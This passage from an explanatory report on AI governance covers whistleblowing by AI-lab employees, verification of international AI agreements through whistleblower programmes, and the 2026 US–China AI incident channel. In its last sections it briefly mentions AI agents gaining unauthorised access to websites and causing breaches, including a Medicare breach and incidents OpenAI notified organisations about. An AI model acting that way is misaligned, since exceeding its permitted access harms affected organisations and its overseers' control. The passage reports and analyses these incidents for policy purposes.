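**An employee in the United States can report to the EU AI Office** through its online tool, which is open to anyone, but has enforceable protection only if their employment contract falls under EU law. California's laws don't protect such a report either, because section 1102.5 doesn't cover breaches of EU law and SB 53's list of recipients includes no foreign body.

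A separate federal law punishes stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. A sincere safety warning to a European regulator seems unlikely to count as that offence, and a prosecution would be surprising. But the employee could lose their job and then have to defend a civil claim without the protection they would have had if they had told a Californian official.

The safer course is to see a lawyer who knows export law, report to an American authority first, and keep technical details out of anything sent abroad. The AI Office needs to know which model to ask about and which test may be missing. The employee doesn't have to supply documents, because the office has been able to demand them from the developer since August 2026.

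A Chinese researcher with the same worry would be in more danger. China's revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data that relate to national security and interests, a phrase broad enough to include much AI research.

### Whistleblowers as a check on agreements between states

If governments agreed to limit dangerous AI development, each would want to know whether the others were cheating. Employees' disclosures could help them find out and so help prevent disputes, although such disclosures can also start them.

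*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use technology, such as security features in AI chips or devices that record the data passing between them. The other three are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. The checks would cover work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, so they might miss the mid-sized company in the ten-day example.

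A whistleblower programme would let staff report breaches of the agreement to a verifier, a body that checks compliance for the other parties. Reports would be narrow in scope and stay out of the press. The proposal includes secure visits to the verifier and asylum for people who report, to protect staff from their own government. All staff would probably have to make routine visits, because if only people with something to report went, the security services could identify them by watching who visited.

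Baker and colleagues consider such programmes simple, well precedented and ready to use, while the chip-based methods still need substantial research. Beri and Baker add that the risk of exposure could deter a state from cheating. They suggest that the United States offer foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which it normally gives to informants in criminal and terrorism cases.

As in the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one person acts rises with the number who can, but here that is useful. If 100 people know about a violation and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that the verifier hears about it. With ten people, the chance is 18%. A government that wants to cheat will therefore tell as few people as possible and choose them for their loyalty. The Manhattan Project kept many of its workers from knowing what they were building. Baker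 and colleagues say the main weakness of relying on whistleblowers is that it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, which they would not do if they all feared the same police force.

Asylum does little for parents or siblings who stay behind, and it can also reward people for lying. In 1999 an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball sought asylum in Germany and told its intelligence service about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his story at the UN in February 2003 to argue for invading Iraq. He later admitted that he had made it up. A verifier would need some way to check a report before any government acted on it, which is one reason to combine whistleblowers' reports with the technical methods.

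Governments would also have to accept the scheme at home. Under current law, an American engineer who told an international verifier about a secret training run could break export rules or the Espionage Act. Washington would have to legalise such reports by Americans before it could expect Beijing to do the same. Both governments would worry that a spy could use the visits to hand over model designs. Together, these problems make the scheme politically much harder than its simple design suggests.

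### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have no agreement of that kind, but they have promised to tell each other about AI incidents. The idea goes back to a 2023 meeting between the two presidents in California. People who attended talks in Switzerland in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the talks went badly because the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

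On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which match closely except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

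Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and held its first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has said later talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The researcher's worry about viruses would fit the second topic, but discussing a topic doesn't necessarily oblige either side to report incidents related to it.

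In November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He gave no starting date (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

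Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. By early December neither government had said publicly that the channel was open, and there was no public report of anyone using it.

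The US and China still have to decide how serious an incident must be. Experts gave Voice of America different answers in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the Medicare one would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents, so a low threshold could produce so many alerts that important ones are missed. A high threshold would leave out small breaches that look like spying.

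A government can only pass on what it knows, and Triolo points out that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. If a company stays silent, an employee's report to a regulator may be the only way its government finds out. Even a working channel would probably be used too late to help the researcher in the ten-day example, because a planned release isn't yet an incident. American officials would have nothing to report until someone had misused the weights, and by then there would be copies in China too.
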